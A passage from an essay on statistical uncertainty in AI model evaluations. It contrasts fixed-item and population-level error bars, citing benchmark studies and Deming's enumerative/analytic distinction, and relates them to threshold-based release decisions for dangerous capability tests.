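These intervals assume that the score's error follows a bell curve and that the evaluator has estimated the curve's width well. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with 40 items. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty on small, specialised benchmarks, often dramatically.

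For the invented model, the effect is small. O'Neill's intervals use Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for the estimated variance, and this widens the superpopulation interval by half a point at each end. The fixed-item interval has a different weakness, because a model that succeeds ten times out of ten on an item may still fail sometimes. If the model failed 1% of the time on the 16 items it seems to have mastered, and succeeded 1% of the time on the 20 that seem beyond it, the standard error would be 0.9 points instead of 0.8.

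The approximation breaks down when a model fails every run, which is a common and welcome result in a dangerous capability evaluation. Every estimated variance is then zero, and every formula above gives an interval from 0% to 0%, so an exact calculation is more sensible. If the model fails all 400 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's average success rate on these 40 items is below about 0.75%, or 3/400. For the superpopulation, the bound is about 7%, because a population in which the model reliably solves 7% of the items would still produce a set of 40 unsolved ones about one time in twenty. More runs of the same items would lower the first bound but not the second.

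### Predictions for the items that nobody ran

If many earlier models have attempted a bank, the evaluator can also use their results to help predict which items outside the random sample a new model will solve. Prediction-powered inference can average these predictions and correct that average by the average prediction error in the sample, as model-assisted surveys do.

With this method, what matters is how much the prediction errors vary, rather than how much the items do. Mozer gives the variance around the bank's average as (1 − n/N) times the variance of the prediction errors, divided by n. In Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, the formula uses the correlation r between predictions and outcomes. If the evaluator gives the predictions the best possible weight, the between-item part becomes

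(1 − n/N) × (1 − r²) × B/n

Emmenegger and colleagues choose the finite version because evaluators often build a test set in advance and treat it as the population of interest. Their case study uses a fixed list of questions about an election to check whether language models change the substance of their answers when told about a user's politics or background. People rated how much the answers differed.

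The version for a superpopulation has an extra term, the variance of the outcomes divided by N, the size of the bank. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, split the error into the same two brackets as above, add this term to go from the bank to the superpopulation, and calculate both intervals from the same data. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* has an equivalent split for a wider class of estimates, and points out that the extra term is the same however one selects the sample. Predictions don't reduce it either, because they can stand in for runs on the bank's remaining items but can't add items to the bank.

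The gap between the two targets therefore grows as the predictions improve. Suppose the invented model's 40 items are a random draw from a bank of 400, with the same B and W:

| Quality of the predictions | Standard error for the bank | Standard error for the superpopulation |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 7.2 points | 7.6 points |
| Correlation of 0.9 with the true success rates | 3.2 points | 4.0 points |
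| Perfect | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |

Mozer considers the practical difference between the two intervals negligible in typical applications, with hundreds of labelled units and thousands or tens of thousands in the pool. That is also true here when predictions are weak or absent. With good predictions, however, the superpopulation interval is already a quarter wider when the bank is ten times the size of the sample, and an evaluator who reports the narrower interval can make a claim only about the bank.

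Papers on these methods estimate different quantities, even when they share an author. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) estimates a language model's accuracy on a fixed bank of questions. Wu, Nair and Candès object to treating the questions as independent draws because curated test suites often include adversarial and unusual cases, which need not represent what users ask. Their method uses older models' results to choose informative questions, and weights each answer according to the probability of choosing that question, much as Horvitz and Thompson did. Uniform random sampling needs up to five times as many questions to give equally narrow intervals.

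Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, assume independent draws, so their target is a superpopulation. One of their applications uses chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts are among patients over and under 40. The aim is to learn about patients in general, and the X-rays in the file matter only as evidence about them. Test items could likewise serve as evidence about a wider population, or they could be the whole population of interest.

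The fixed-bank method of Wu and colleagues treats the model's result on each question as a fixed 0 or 1. It therefore estimates the score from one particular pass through the bank, and its interval leaves out some of the random variation between runs, as in the overcorrection that Jeff warned about. The omission is tiny for a bank of thousands of questions but could be a couple of points for 60 agent tasks with one run each.

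Choosing items by prediction can also produce very unreliable intervals when successes are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* includes a test on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform random sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the initial predictions. These assigned 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the method seldom sampled them, and a sample without them underestimates both the rate and its uncertainty. The same problem could arise with a bank of attack tasks that a model solves only occasionally, particularly if the predictions come from older models that never solved them.

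## How much do the two error bars differ in measured evaluations?

With ten runs per item, the invented model's standard error is 0.8 points for the 40 items in the test and 7.6 points for new items of the same kind. The gap is so large because the example has very few items that the model solves only sometimes. Researchers have measured both error bars on real models, and most of the gaps are smaller than this one but still large enough to matter near a threshold.

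### Ninety-nine coding problems

In March 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and gave them to 16 models from five companies. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge marked the programs. One model returned nothing for one problem under one prompt, so the researchers dropped that problem for every model, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

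They calculated an interval for each of the two targets, and also the pooled interval, which treats all of a model's runs as independent. These are the widths of the 95% intervals for three of the models, in percentage points from end to end:

| Model | Score | For these 99 problems | Pooled | For new problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
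| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

In the median case, the pooled interval is 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems in the test, so the two correct intervals differ by a factor of about four. The models were quite consistent, passing or failing all five runs on about 80% of problems. Qwen-Turbo varied least between runs, and its two intervals differ almost tenfold, like those of the invented model.

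Zhou and colleagues also checked the intervals on simulated results, for which they knew the true scores. The interval for new problems contained the population score about 95% of the time, as it should. The pooled interval contained it 60% to 72% of the time, and the fixed-item interval only 12% to 48%. An evaluator who reports the fixed-item interval as if it covered new problems would miss the population score more than half the time.

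When they ranked the 16 models by score, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours were too close to separate at the 95% level if the ranking was meant to hold for new problems. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 69.1% and Qwen-Plus, the next model, scored 63.6%. But the published widths imply that the difference on these 99 problems is 5.5 ± 3.1 points, which is clearly more than random variation between runs would explain. By the same calculation, five or six of those 12 pairs differ on the problems in the test.

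NIST also found pairs of models that differed only in benchmark accuracy when it evaluated 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST could narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by using a mixed model, which makes more assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. It also found that GPQA-Diamond's difficulty labels had little relation to which questions were hard for the models, so how hard people think untested items are may be a poor predictor of a model's results on them.

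### Two models, or one model and a threshold

Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that, across many benchmarks, the noise from repeated runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This looks like the opposite of the previous result because Wang's comparisons were paired.

If a new set of questions happens to be easy, both models' scores go up, and the difference between them changes much less. In the notation used for a single score, the between-item variance of the difference is

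B₁ + B₂ − 2C

where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' between-item variances and C is the covariance of their success rates across items. Language models tend to find the same questions hard, so C is large and cancels most of the other two terms. The runs of the two models are independent, so their within-item variances add up in full.

A threshold of 50% stays the same whether the items are easy or hard. It therefore has no covariance with the model's score, and none of B cancels.

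Wang measured strong cancellation on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of the difference between two models' scores as the randomness of a single run did. For two coding models trained from the same starting point, it contributed about a sixth as much. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models need to score 12 points apart for a significant result if the evaluator ignores the pairing and uses one run per problem. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs reduces this to between two and four points.

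Suppose that a newer version of the invented model always solves the four items that the old version solved half the time, and is otherwise identical. The newer version scores 50%, which is the threshold. Its 5-point lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even as an estimate of the lead on further items of that kind, because the two versions perform identically on the other 36. The standard error of the newer version's own score is 8 points. The evaluator therefore has reasonable evidence that the newer version is better, but almost none about which side of the threshold it is on.

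Wang's advice to average over many runs is therefore good for tracking progress between versions, but it does much less for a threshold decision about new items. On the LeetCode problems, unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14% compared with a single run. (Pairing isn't always enough either. Zhou and colleagues used it in their ranking, and most neighbours were still too close to separate.)

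The balance between the two kinds of noise also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, although the total was about the same. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models, lower than in many evaluations, so part of the consistency they measured may come from the low temperature.

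### Forty tasks from eight families

All of these intervals treat the items as independent draws, but test authors often write several variations on one idea or take several tasks from one source. Results on such items tend to be correlated. On the reading test DROP, where questions share passages, accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

Miller also measured this effect on two other benchmarks in 2024. The standard error grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, but by 88% on MGSM, which contains each mathematics question in several languages.

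These ratios can't be applied directly to a test with 40 tasks, because they depend on how many questions share a source. If there are m items in each family and the correlation between results in the same family is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the formula for pooled runs again, with families in place of items and items in place of runs. Solving it for ρ gives a rough correlation for each benchmark. Suppose that the 40 tasks in the invented evaluation are really eight families of five. The correlations would then change its population standard error of 7.6 points as follows:

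| Benchmark | Questions per source | Miller's ratio | Implied correlation | Standard error for eight families of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 8.9 points |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 11.1 points |
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 13.5 points |

With a correlation like DROP's, the 95% interval for the population score would run from about 18% to 72%. Even that is too narrow, because eight families are too few to estimate the variation between families well. Using a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of families, widens it to 13% to 77%. The fixed-item error bar stays at 0.8 points, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same families.

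*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) provides more recent measurements and tests whether an evaluator can predict the effect. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, generates many variants of a school mathematics question from one template. The correlation among variants of the same template was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. When the 100 problems were instead ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

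The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used published results for 129 AI systems and found a correlation within projects of only about 0.04. With that correlation, the simple formula predicts that the standard deviation for eight projects with five tasks each would be 7% larger than for 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. It was actually 4% smaller.

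The reason is the finite population correction, applied to families instead of items. Only ten of the projects have five or more tasks, so a draw of eight covers most of them and leaves little room for luck in which projects come up. Without the correction, Qiu's more detailed formula predicts an increase of 24%. (Giving every project the same chance had a cost of its own, as it moved the average score three to four points below the score on all 500 tasks.)

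How much it matters that the test has only eight families therefore depends on how many other families the result is supposed to cover. If a hacking test covers eight of the ten kinds of attack that concern the evaluator, the grouping may widen the error bar only a little. If there are hundreds of kinds, the correction is close to one, and the grouping widens the error bar by almost the full amount.

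With so few families, a test provides little information about how families differ. A common remedy is to resample whole families from the results and see how much the score varies. In Qiu's experiments, nominal 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Using a correlation estimated from other data to widen the ordinary interval raised these rates to at least 93%. On SWE-bench, the results of three earlier AI systems were enough to estimate this correlation for a typical new system, though individual systems varied a lot around that value.

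### Small tests and scores near zero

Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual interval, based on the normal approximation, on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each they generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

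Two alternatives worked well at every size. One was a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every accuracy is equally likely. The other was the Wilson interval, which calculates the variance at each candidate accuracy instead of only at the observed one.

The usual interval and the Wilson interval differ little for scores in the middle of the range. If a model gets one run at each of 40 items and solves 18, the usual interval is 30% to 60% and the Wilson interval is 31% to 60%. If it solves only one item, the usual interval is −2% to 7% and the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 13%. With a threshold of 10%, an evaluator using the usual interval would conclude that the model is below the threshold, but one using the Wilson interval could not.

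Real tests have this problem too. Bowyer and colleagues show that, for a 20-question test of tool use, some of the usual intervals extend beyond 0% or 100% and others have zero width. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of space mission planning, has five cases in each family of tasks. Its bootstrap intervals also have zero width when an agent fails all five, and the paper warns that this doesn't establish zero performance on unseen cases.

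The Wilson interval assumes one run per item and independent items. Applying it to all the runs together, as the LeetCode study does for its pooled interval, doesn't help. Grouped items also cause problems. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, Miller's adjusted standard error still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sizes.

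These simulations concern the population score. For the fixed items, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) derives intervals that contain the true value at least 95% of the time for any number of items and runs, whatever the model's chance of success on each item. An evaluator can use them for the average score, the share of items that the model solves at least half the time, or the share it would solve at least once in a thousand attempts.

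Ye also calculates how much fixing the problems reduces the variance in the share that a model solves at least k times in 128 runs. The calculation uses a distribution fitted to stored results from several older models. Taking the median across values of k, the variance with fixed problems is about 6% of the variance with randomly drawn problems, so the standard error is about a quarter as large.

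A common shortcut is to treat the observed success rates as exact and bootstrap over the problems. Its coverage was demonstrably below 95% in 41 of 135 simulated settings. It can fail badly when estimating whether a model ever solves a problem, because a model that fails in all 32 runs may still have a true success rate above zero. For the same reason, Ye's method gives only a lower bound on the share of problems the model could solve with unlimited attempts. This limit matters for security tests, because an attacker may be able to try many more times than the evaluator did.

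### What carries over to agentic safety tests

Most of these measurements come from exercises with short, automatically checked answers. A dangerous capability evaluation may instead have a few dozen tasks that each take an agent hours, and the evaluator can do only a few runs. The formulas still apply if the runs are independent, but the relative sizes of the two kinds of variance may be quite different.

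Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this balance on two benchmarks, running most models 64 times per question. GAIA questions require several steps and often tools. FRAMES, from which they took a random sample of 50 questions, tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The between-item share of the variance ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES.

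Two other agent benchmarks from 2026 report the same statistic. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office assistants in simulated workspaces and records how often they act unsafely on its safety tasks. Its pilot found a share of 0.48, so *ClawsBench* calculates intervals by resampling whole tasks. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, differences between runs were larger than differences between scenarios on all nine measures.

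If ρ is the between-item share, the population error bar is √(1 + Kρ/(1 − ρ)) times as wide as the fixed-item one, where K is the number of runs per item. With ten runs, the published shares imply these ratios:

| Evaluation | Between-item share | Population error bar divided by fixed-item error bar |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.59 to 0.95 | 3.9 to 14 |
| GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 to 0.77 | 2.3 to 5.9 |
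| FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.50 to 0.71 | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| *ClawsBench*, pilot | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| *EVA-Bench*, task completion | 0.27 to 0.31 | 2.2 to 2.3 |

So the two error bars also differ for agents, but by a different amount than on the coding problems. None of these benchmarks is a dangerous capability evaluation, and I would not use any row of the table as a default for one.

The lowest between-item share on GAIA came from the hardest questions, where GPT-4o solved only 6.6% and about 70% of the variance was between runs. Safety tests often produce low scores, so extra runs may help them more than the LeetCode results suggest. It is less clear how the between-item share changes as models improve. GPT-5 had a higher share than GPT-4o at all three levels of GAIA, but on the LeetCode problems the models with the highest scores had some of the lowest shares.

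The warning against pooling fully applies here. Mustahsan and colleagues explain the two kinds of variance correctly, but the first standard error they recommend divides by the total number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, with 64 runs per question, that would make the interval for new questions about 4.5 times too narrow.

Ye's intervals are less practical for expensive tests. The paper tries them with 32 to 512 runs per item, which would mean 1,280 to 20,480 agent runs for 40 tasks. With only 30 items, the intervals were still more than 30 points wide for one measure of how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally.

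A small agentic test that runs each item only once gives an unreliable score even for those items. *AstroAgentBench* ran one agent three times on the same five planning cases, and its average scores were 44, 27 and 34 out of 100. One of the zeros in the first pass came from a technical failure before the agent had started. In a test this small, the fixed-item error bar is wide too, and a broken connection can move the score by several points.

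Some evaluators defend very small agentic tests because nobody can solve the tasks by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, since evaluators would need no larger sample if a model solved an important open problem. But such a test is informative mainly when the model succeeds. One success at a truly dangerous task may be enough to show that a model has the ability, but a model would probably fail a handful of very hard tasks anyway, so its failures are little evidence of what else it can do.

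Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts at the same tasks cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. None of the intervals in these studies accounts for that error, because the test results contain no information about how the mix differs from the tasks that matter.

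## Which population does a deployment decision need?

These measurements show how wide the two error bars are, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know which one to use. The statistician W. Edwards Deming faced a similar choice in censuses, farm trials and factories, and said it depends on how the result will be used.

### Acting on the units or on what produced them

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, calls a study enumerative if somebody will act on the listed units themselves. For example, a merchant tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide how much to offer for it. The US census is enumerative when Congress uses it to allot seats, because an area's seats depend on how many people live there, not why they live there. A study is analytic if the action concerns the process that produced the units, with the aim of improving future results.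 Farmers who compare two wheat varieties on test plots care about next year's wheat, not the crop they just weighed.

Deming distinguishes enumerative from analytic studies by imagining a 100% sample. A study is enumerative if examining every unit on the list would completely answer its question, apart from any faults in the measuring method. It is analytic if even that would leave the question unanswered. For example, doctors may know exactly how every patient in a trial responded to a drug and still not know how the next patients will respond.

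Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, argued that a census must be complete to serve as an official count, but that it is only a sample when people use it for scientific generalizations, because the data are about the past and the inferences are about the future. In 1953, Deming wrote that a complete census used for analytic purposes still has about a quarter of the sampling error of a 6% sample (quoted in Champ and Sills, *Process, Population, and Sample*, 2022).

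The formulas for an item bank give the same figure. The between-item variance around a superpopulation's average is B/n for a sample and B/N for the whole bank. When n is 6% of N, the whole bank's standard error is therefore √0.06, or 0.245, times the sample's.

Statisticians sometimes call analytic estimates "estimates for a superpopulation", according to *Sample survey theory and methods*. The population score is an analytic estimate, whereas the fixed-item score belongs to an enumerative study.

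### Is a release decision analytic?

If an evaluator ran each of the 40 items in the invented evaluation a million times, they would know the fixed-item score almost exactly. The company would still not know whether to release the model, because the harm it fears would come from other tasks. The decision is therefore analytic by Deming's criterion. The model corresponds to the variety of wheat, and the test items to the plots. The company can regret releasing the model or holding it back, just as someone can regret adopting a new industrial process or keeping the old one.

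But making that decision often involves answering an enumerative question first. A safety policy might require extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on these 40 items. Whether a model has reached that score depends only on its answers to those 40 items, much as an area's number of seats in Congress depends on how many people live there.

| Question | Would examining every listed unit settle it? | Kind of study |
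|---|---|---|
| How much is this shipload of ore worth? | Yes | Enumerative |
| Has the model reached 50% on the agreed 40 items? | Yes | Enumerative |
| Which wheat should farmers plant next year? | No | Analytic |
| Was 50% on these items a sensible threshold? | No | Analytic |
| Should the company release the model? | No | Analytic |

The population score doesn't fit the analytic rows perfectly either. Taken literally, the process that produced the test items is a group of authors with a brief, but the company is deciding about a model that will work on tasks chosen by other people. Further items by the same authors are closer to those tasks than the original items only in that the model hasn't attempted them in the test.

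### The case for the fixed-item score

Anyone with the items and access to the model can check a fixed-item score by repeating the test. If two laboratories each ran the invented model ten times on the 40 items, their scores would be within about two points of each other 95% of the time. A five-point gap would suggest a difference in something other than chance, such as the tools or the prompts. An auditor can't check a population score as closely, because the check requires writing 40 new items of the same kind, and chance alone could easily make the new score differ from the old one by 15 or 20 points.

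The fixed-item score also suits a trigger agreed in advance. If a company promises safeguards once a model reaches 50% on a particular set of items, outsiders can hold it to that. But with a promise that covers all items of that kind, the company and its critics can argue after the test about which items count.

A trigger can allow for the difficulty of the items. Suppose the people who set the threshold studied the 40 items and judged that a dangerous model would solve half of them. If the items had been easier, they would have required a higher score, so the model would have been no closer to the threshold. Part of the between-item variance would then cancel, as it does when two models attempt the same items. This depends on how well people can judge which items will be hard for a model. They may not judge this well, since NIST found that the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond had little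 relation to models' results. None of the variance cancels if someone picked 50% as a round number before the items existed.

The fixed-item score also has the advantage of not requiring an invented population of items. It does involve a hypothetical population of runs, because it is the average the model would reach over endless attempts. But a random number generator produces much of the variation between runs, and the evaluator can get more runs by paying for more computing.

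Finally, some items matter in themselves. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the learner aims to memorize the answers. Another example is P versus NP, an important problem in computer science. A dangerous capability evaluation could contain such items. If one asks for a complete attack on a particular piece of software that hospitals use, a model that solves it has produced something harmful, whether or not the item represents other software. In the insider example from Gekker and colleagues, the site uses only a few security products, so a test could include all of them. The test would still cover what the insider would face only until the site updates its products.

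### The case for the population score

Most test items don't matter in themselves. A model does no damage by solving a hacking puzzle on a test server, and a malicious user has no reason to attempt that puzzle. Deming criticizes a textbook exercise with the same feature, in which somebody tests how long 19 chutes from two batches take to burn, then asks whether the "two populations" are identical. Deming asks which populations the textbook means, since the tested chutes have burned up and only the manufacturing processes could matter.

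The choice of items is also partly accidental. The authors might have thought of other puzzles in a different week, and a server fault may have removed an item the model would have solved. In Wang's example, two models that never change their answers get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. With another sample of questions, each score would typically differ by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence of greater ability.

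A developer can also change the fixed-item score without changing the model's ability. If the solutions to the 40 items got into the training data, the model might solve all of them and be no more dangerous than before. If the developer trained the model to fail those items, an auditor who repeated the test would confirm the low score, but the model might still help an attacker with a similar task that wasn't in the test.

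The fixed-item score is the right one for deciding whether a model has reached an agreed trigger, provided that the agreement names the items. The arguments for the population score are better when the question is what the model could do after release. Those arguments concern what the evaluator wants to know, but they don't establish that the usual formula can measure it.

### Imaginary populations

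Berk and Freedman (2001) argue in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* that formulas of this kind often can't. They write about criminology, where researchers often use whatever data are available. In their main example, a researcher asks the women in one shelter for victims of domestic violence whether they want restraining orders. The researcher could treat these women as the whole population. This makes sense for planning the shelter's services and involves no sampling error, but it allows no conclusions about other shelters or future residents. Alternatively, the researcher could assume that the women are a random sample of everyone who stayed in the area's shelters in the past year. This is a real population, but the women were not randomly drawn from it.

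The researcher could also imagine a population of all the residents that the same social processes might have produced. Berk and Freedman call this essentially circular, because the population is defined only as the one from which the data are a random sample. They conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Miller's hypothetical super-population of questions, which underlies the usual error bar on a language model's score, seems to be the kind of population they mean.

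They also doubt that the units in such data are independent. Shelter staff who have had trouble with one resident may turn away similar women later, so one admission affects the next. Similarly, a test author who has just written a puzzle about a badly configured server might write two more like it, or might avoid the subject afterward.

Berk and Freedman show by simulation how much dependence between cases can affect the standard error. In their example, a probation officer has a 50% chance of citing a person for a violation if the officer cited the previous person, and a 10% chance if not. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct figure is 5.8. In another version, the chance of a citation depends on the officer's decision in one of the previous four cases, picked at random. The correct standard error is then 6.2 points, even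 though the correlation between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, down from 0.40 in the first version.

A correlation of 0.12 would be very hard to detect in a 40-item test, because estimating it from 40 consecutive items gives a standard error of about 0.16. If dependence widened the invented evaluation's error bar by the same proportion, its population standard error would be about 12 points instead of 7.6. An evaluator can adjust for families of items with a known common source, but may have no record of which item gave an author the idea for another.

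### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that the population is less imaginary than it sounds. Champ and Sills argue that researchers are usually interested in a process, and that the population is everything the process has generated or could have generated. In their example, somebody spins a penny 200 times and gets 83 heads. Few people would conclude that the chance of heads is exactly 41.5%. That figure is an estimate with a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the standard error makes sense even though most of the possible spins will never happen.

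This is a good answer to the objection that an unlisted population is meaningless. A team of authors with a written brief is also a real process, and a company could order another 40 items from it. But the analogy is weaker for independence, because a penny hardly changes when it is spun, whereas authors learn, get bored and run out of ideas. Champ and Sills quote a textbook that defines the population as everything a process would produce if it ran forever in its present state, but a team of authors doesn't stay in its present state for long. Berk and Freedman ask researchers to explain how their data arose and why the result should resemble a random sample, which is difficult to do for a team of authors, though easy for a penny.

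A different defence accepts that the assumption is false. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) treats probability models as idealizations that can be useful without being true. It applies this to Bayesian probabilities too, so switching to a Bayesian interval wouldn't avoid the problem. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, recommends a similar approach called statistical pragmatism, which emphasizes the assumptions that connect a model with the data. On this view, the standard error of 7.6 points estimates how much the score would vary if somebody drew sets of 40 at random from a pool as varied as these items, which is a useful indication of how much luck could matter. Whether real authors produce items in a way that resembles such a draw is still an empirical question, and a single set of items provides little evidence for answering it.

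A more modest claim is that the wider interval is a minimum allowance for the choice of items. An evaluator who uses the fixed-item interval to draw conclusions about other tasks sets this allowance to zero, which is clearly too low when the model always solves some items and never solves others. The usual formula sets it to B/n. If the items resemble each other as Berk and Freedman describe, the right figure is larger, and differences between the test and real attacks add further uncertainty. The wider interval can therefore justify doubt more easily than confidence. If it includes the threshold, the data don't establish that the model is below the threshold on further items. If it lies entirely below the threshold, the evaluator still has to consider what the formula leaves out.

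However, B/n is not always a minimum, because authors who follow a plan can make their sets more alike than random draws would be. Suppose they always write 20 easier items and 20 harder ones, and the 20 items that the invented model never solves are exactly the harder ones. Only variation within each group then changes the score from one set to the next. The model averages 90% on the easier items, with a variance of 0.042, and its results on the harder items don't vary, so the standard error is 2.3 points instead of 7.6. The smaller figure is probably too low, because 20 failures are compatible with a model that can solve up to 14% of such items. Bean and colleagues found in their review of benchmarks that planned coverage is common. An evaluator should therefore find out how the items were chosen before calling the wider interval a minimum.

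Kline and Masten describe a method that does not need the hypothetical population. They write mainly about experiments, but the same reasoning applies to samples. The researcher finds every value of the target that is consistent with the data, then states assumptions about the unobserved values and shows how much each assumption narrows the range.

The evaluator ran 40 of the 60 items in the bank, and the model averaged 45%. Its average over the whole bank would be 30% if it failed the other 20 items and 63% if it solved them all. To reach the 50% threshold, it would need to average 60% on the untested items. So, apart from luck in the runs, the evaluator can conclude that the model is below the threshold unless the untested items are at least 15 points easier for it than the tested ones. Anyone who has read the items can form an opinion about whether they are. If the evaluator picked the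 40 at random, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in that direction, about one time in eight.

For a finite bank, this fully answers the objection about imaginary populations. It helps much less with an unlimited bank, because 40 items are a negligible share of it and the data alone are consistent with any average from 0% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires assumptions. If further items were five points easier on average, the model would be at the threshold.

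Berk and Freedman recommend actually repeating the study rather than imagining a repeat. For an evaluation, this would mean commissioning a new set of items from the same brief. The new score would test the usual formula, which predicts that the score on 40 new items should be within about 21 points of the old one. One repeat wouldn't measure the variation precisely, but a much larger gap would be a clear warning that the error bar is too narrow.

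### A risk that nobody can compute

Deming's further objection applies to both error bars when they are used to make a release decision. In an enumerative problem, a statistician can reduce the sampling error to any level and calculate the risk of a mistake such as paying $500 too much for the ore. Deming argues that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because nobody has data on future conditions. A large airline once wrote to him that nine of its aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover all the conditions that the aircraft would meet.

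For a language model, future conditions include new software tools, better prompts and changes in the targets' defences. A release decision based on a 95% interval for the population score doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of being wrong, even if every assumption behind the interval is true.

In the 1953 passage, Deming did give the analytic use of a census a sampling error. His objection is consistent with that passage if sampling error is one part of the uncertainty and future conditions, which no formula covers, are another. On that reading, the objection does not refute the claim about a minimum allowance, but it rules out treating the interval as a complete measure of risk.

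Deming thought that knowledge of the subject had to fill the gap. In one project, two years of tests on a railway showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore pellets per car. Statistical theory couldn't predict whether this would continue, but the engineers and accountants were confident that it would, so the result was useful to them. After the airline's letter, Deming decided to make the experts on each project specify the range of stresses in advance, and to explain that the results would be valid only within it. A safety evaluator can do the same for tools, time limits and kinds of target. People who understand the threat then have to argue for any conclusion beyond that range, and others can examine their argument separately from the statistics.

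He also accepted that analytic studies can learn a lot from conditions nobody selected at random. Much scientific knowledge comes from convenient places, such as a particular hospital or the agricultural station at Rothamsted in England. If a properly randomized comparison there shows a large difference between two treatments, that is a real finding, even if those conditions never recur. A model's success at a truly dangerous task is likewise a real finding, whatever population the task came from.

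The average over a wide population may not be what the decision needs. Deming says that if two farming treatments were compared on a random sample of all the arable land in the world, the result would be nearly useless, because an average difference wouldn't show on which soils one treatment is much better. He also quotes his colleague Koller on a heart drug that works badly in patients who have already taken digitalis, another heart medicine. Finding out about those patients is more important than estimating the average effect on everybody with heart failure. The invented model's 45% likewise includes 16 items that it solves every time, and an attacker would learn more from what those items have in common than from the average.

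## When does the choice of population reverse a go/no-go call?

An evaluator who has chosen a population still needs a decision rule, an agreed procedure for turning a score and its error bar into a decision. Under some rules, but not all, a company would release a model if it took the score to estimate one population and hold it back if it took the score to estimate another.

The company makes a false go call when it releases a model whose true score is at or above the threshold. It makes a false stop call when it holds back a model whose true score is below the threshold, or adds safeguards that such a model doesn't need. The true score is the value of the estimand, so a call can be right for the 40 items in a test and wrong for the population they are meant to represent.

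### Three rules for one score

Inspectors face the same problem when they measure a product against a limit. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that writes international guides to measurement, describes three rules they can use. Under simple acceptance, the inspector passes an item if the measured value is within the limit. Under guarded acceptance, the inspector passes an item only if the measured value is inside the limit by a margin that allows for measurement error. Under guarded rejection, the inspector fails an item only if the measured value is outside the limit by such a margin.

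All three have counterparts in dangerous capability evaluations. The company can compare the score alone with the threshold. It can release the model only after a rule-out, when the upper end of the interval is below the threshold. Or it can hold the model back only after a rule-in, when the lower end is above. For the invented model, which scored 45% against a threshold of 50%, the rules give these calls:

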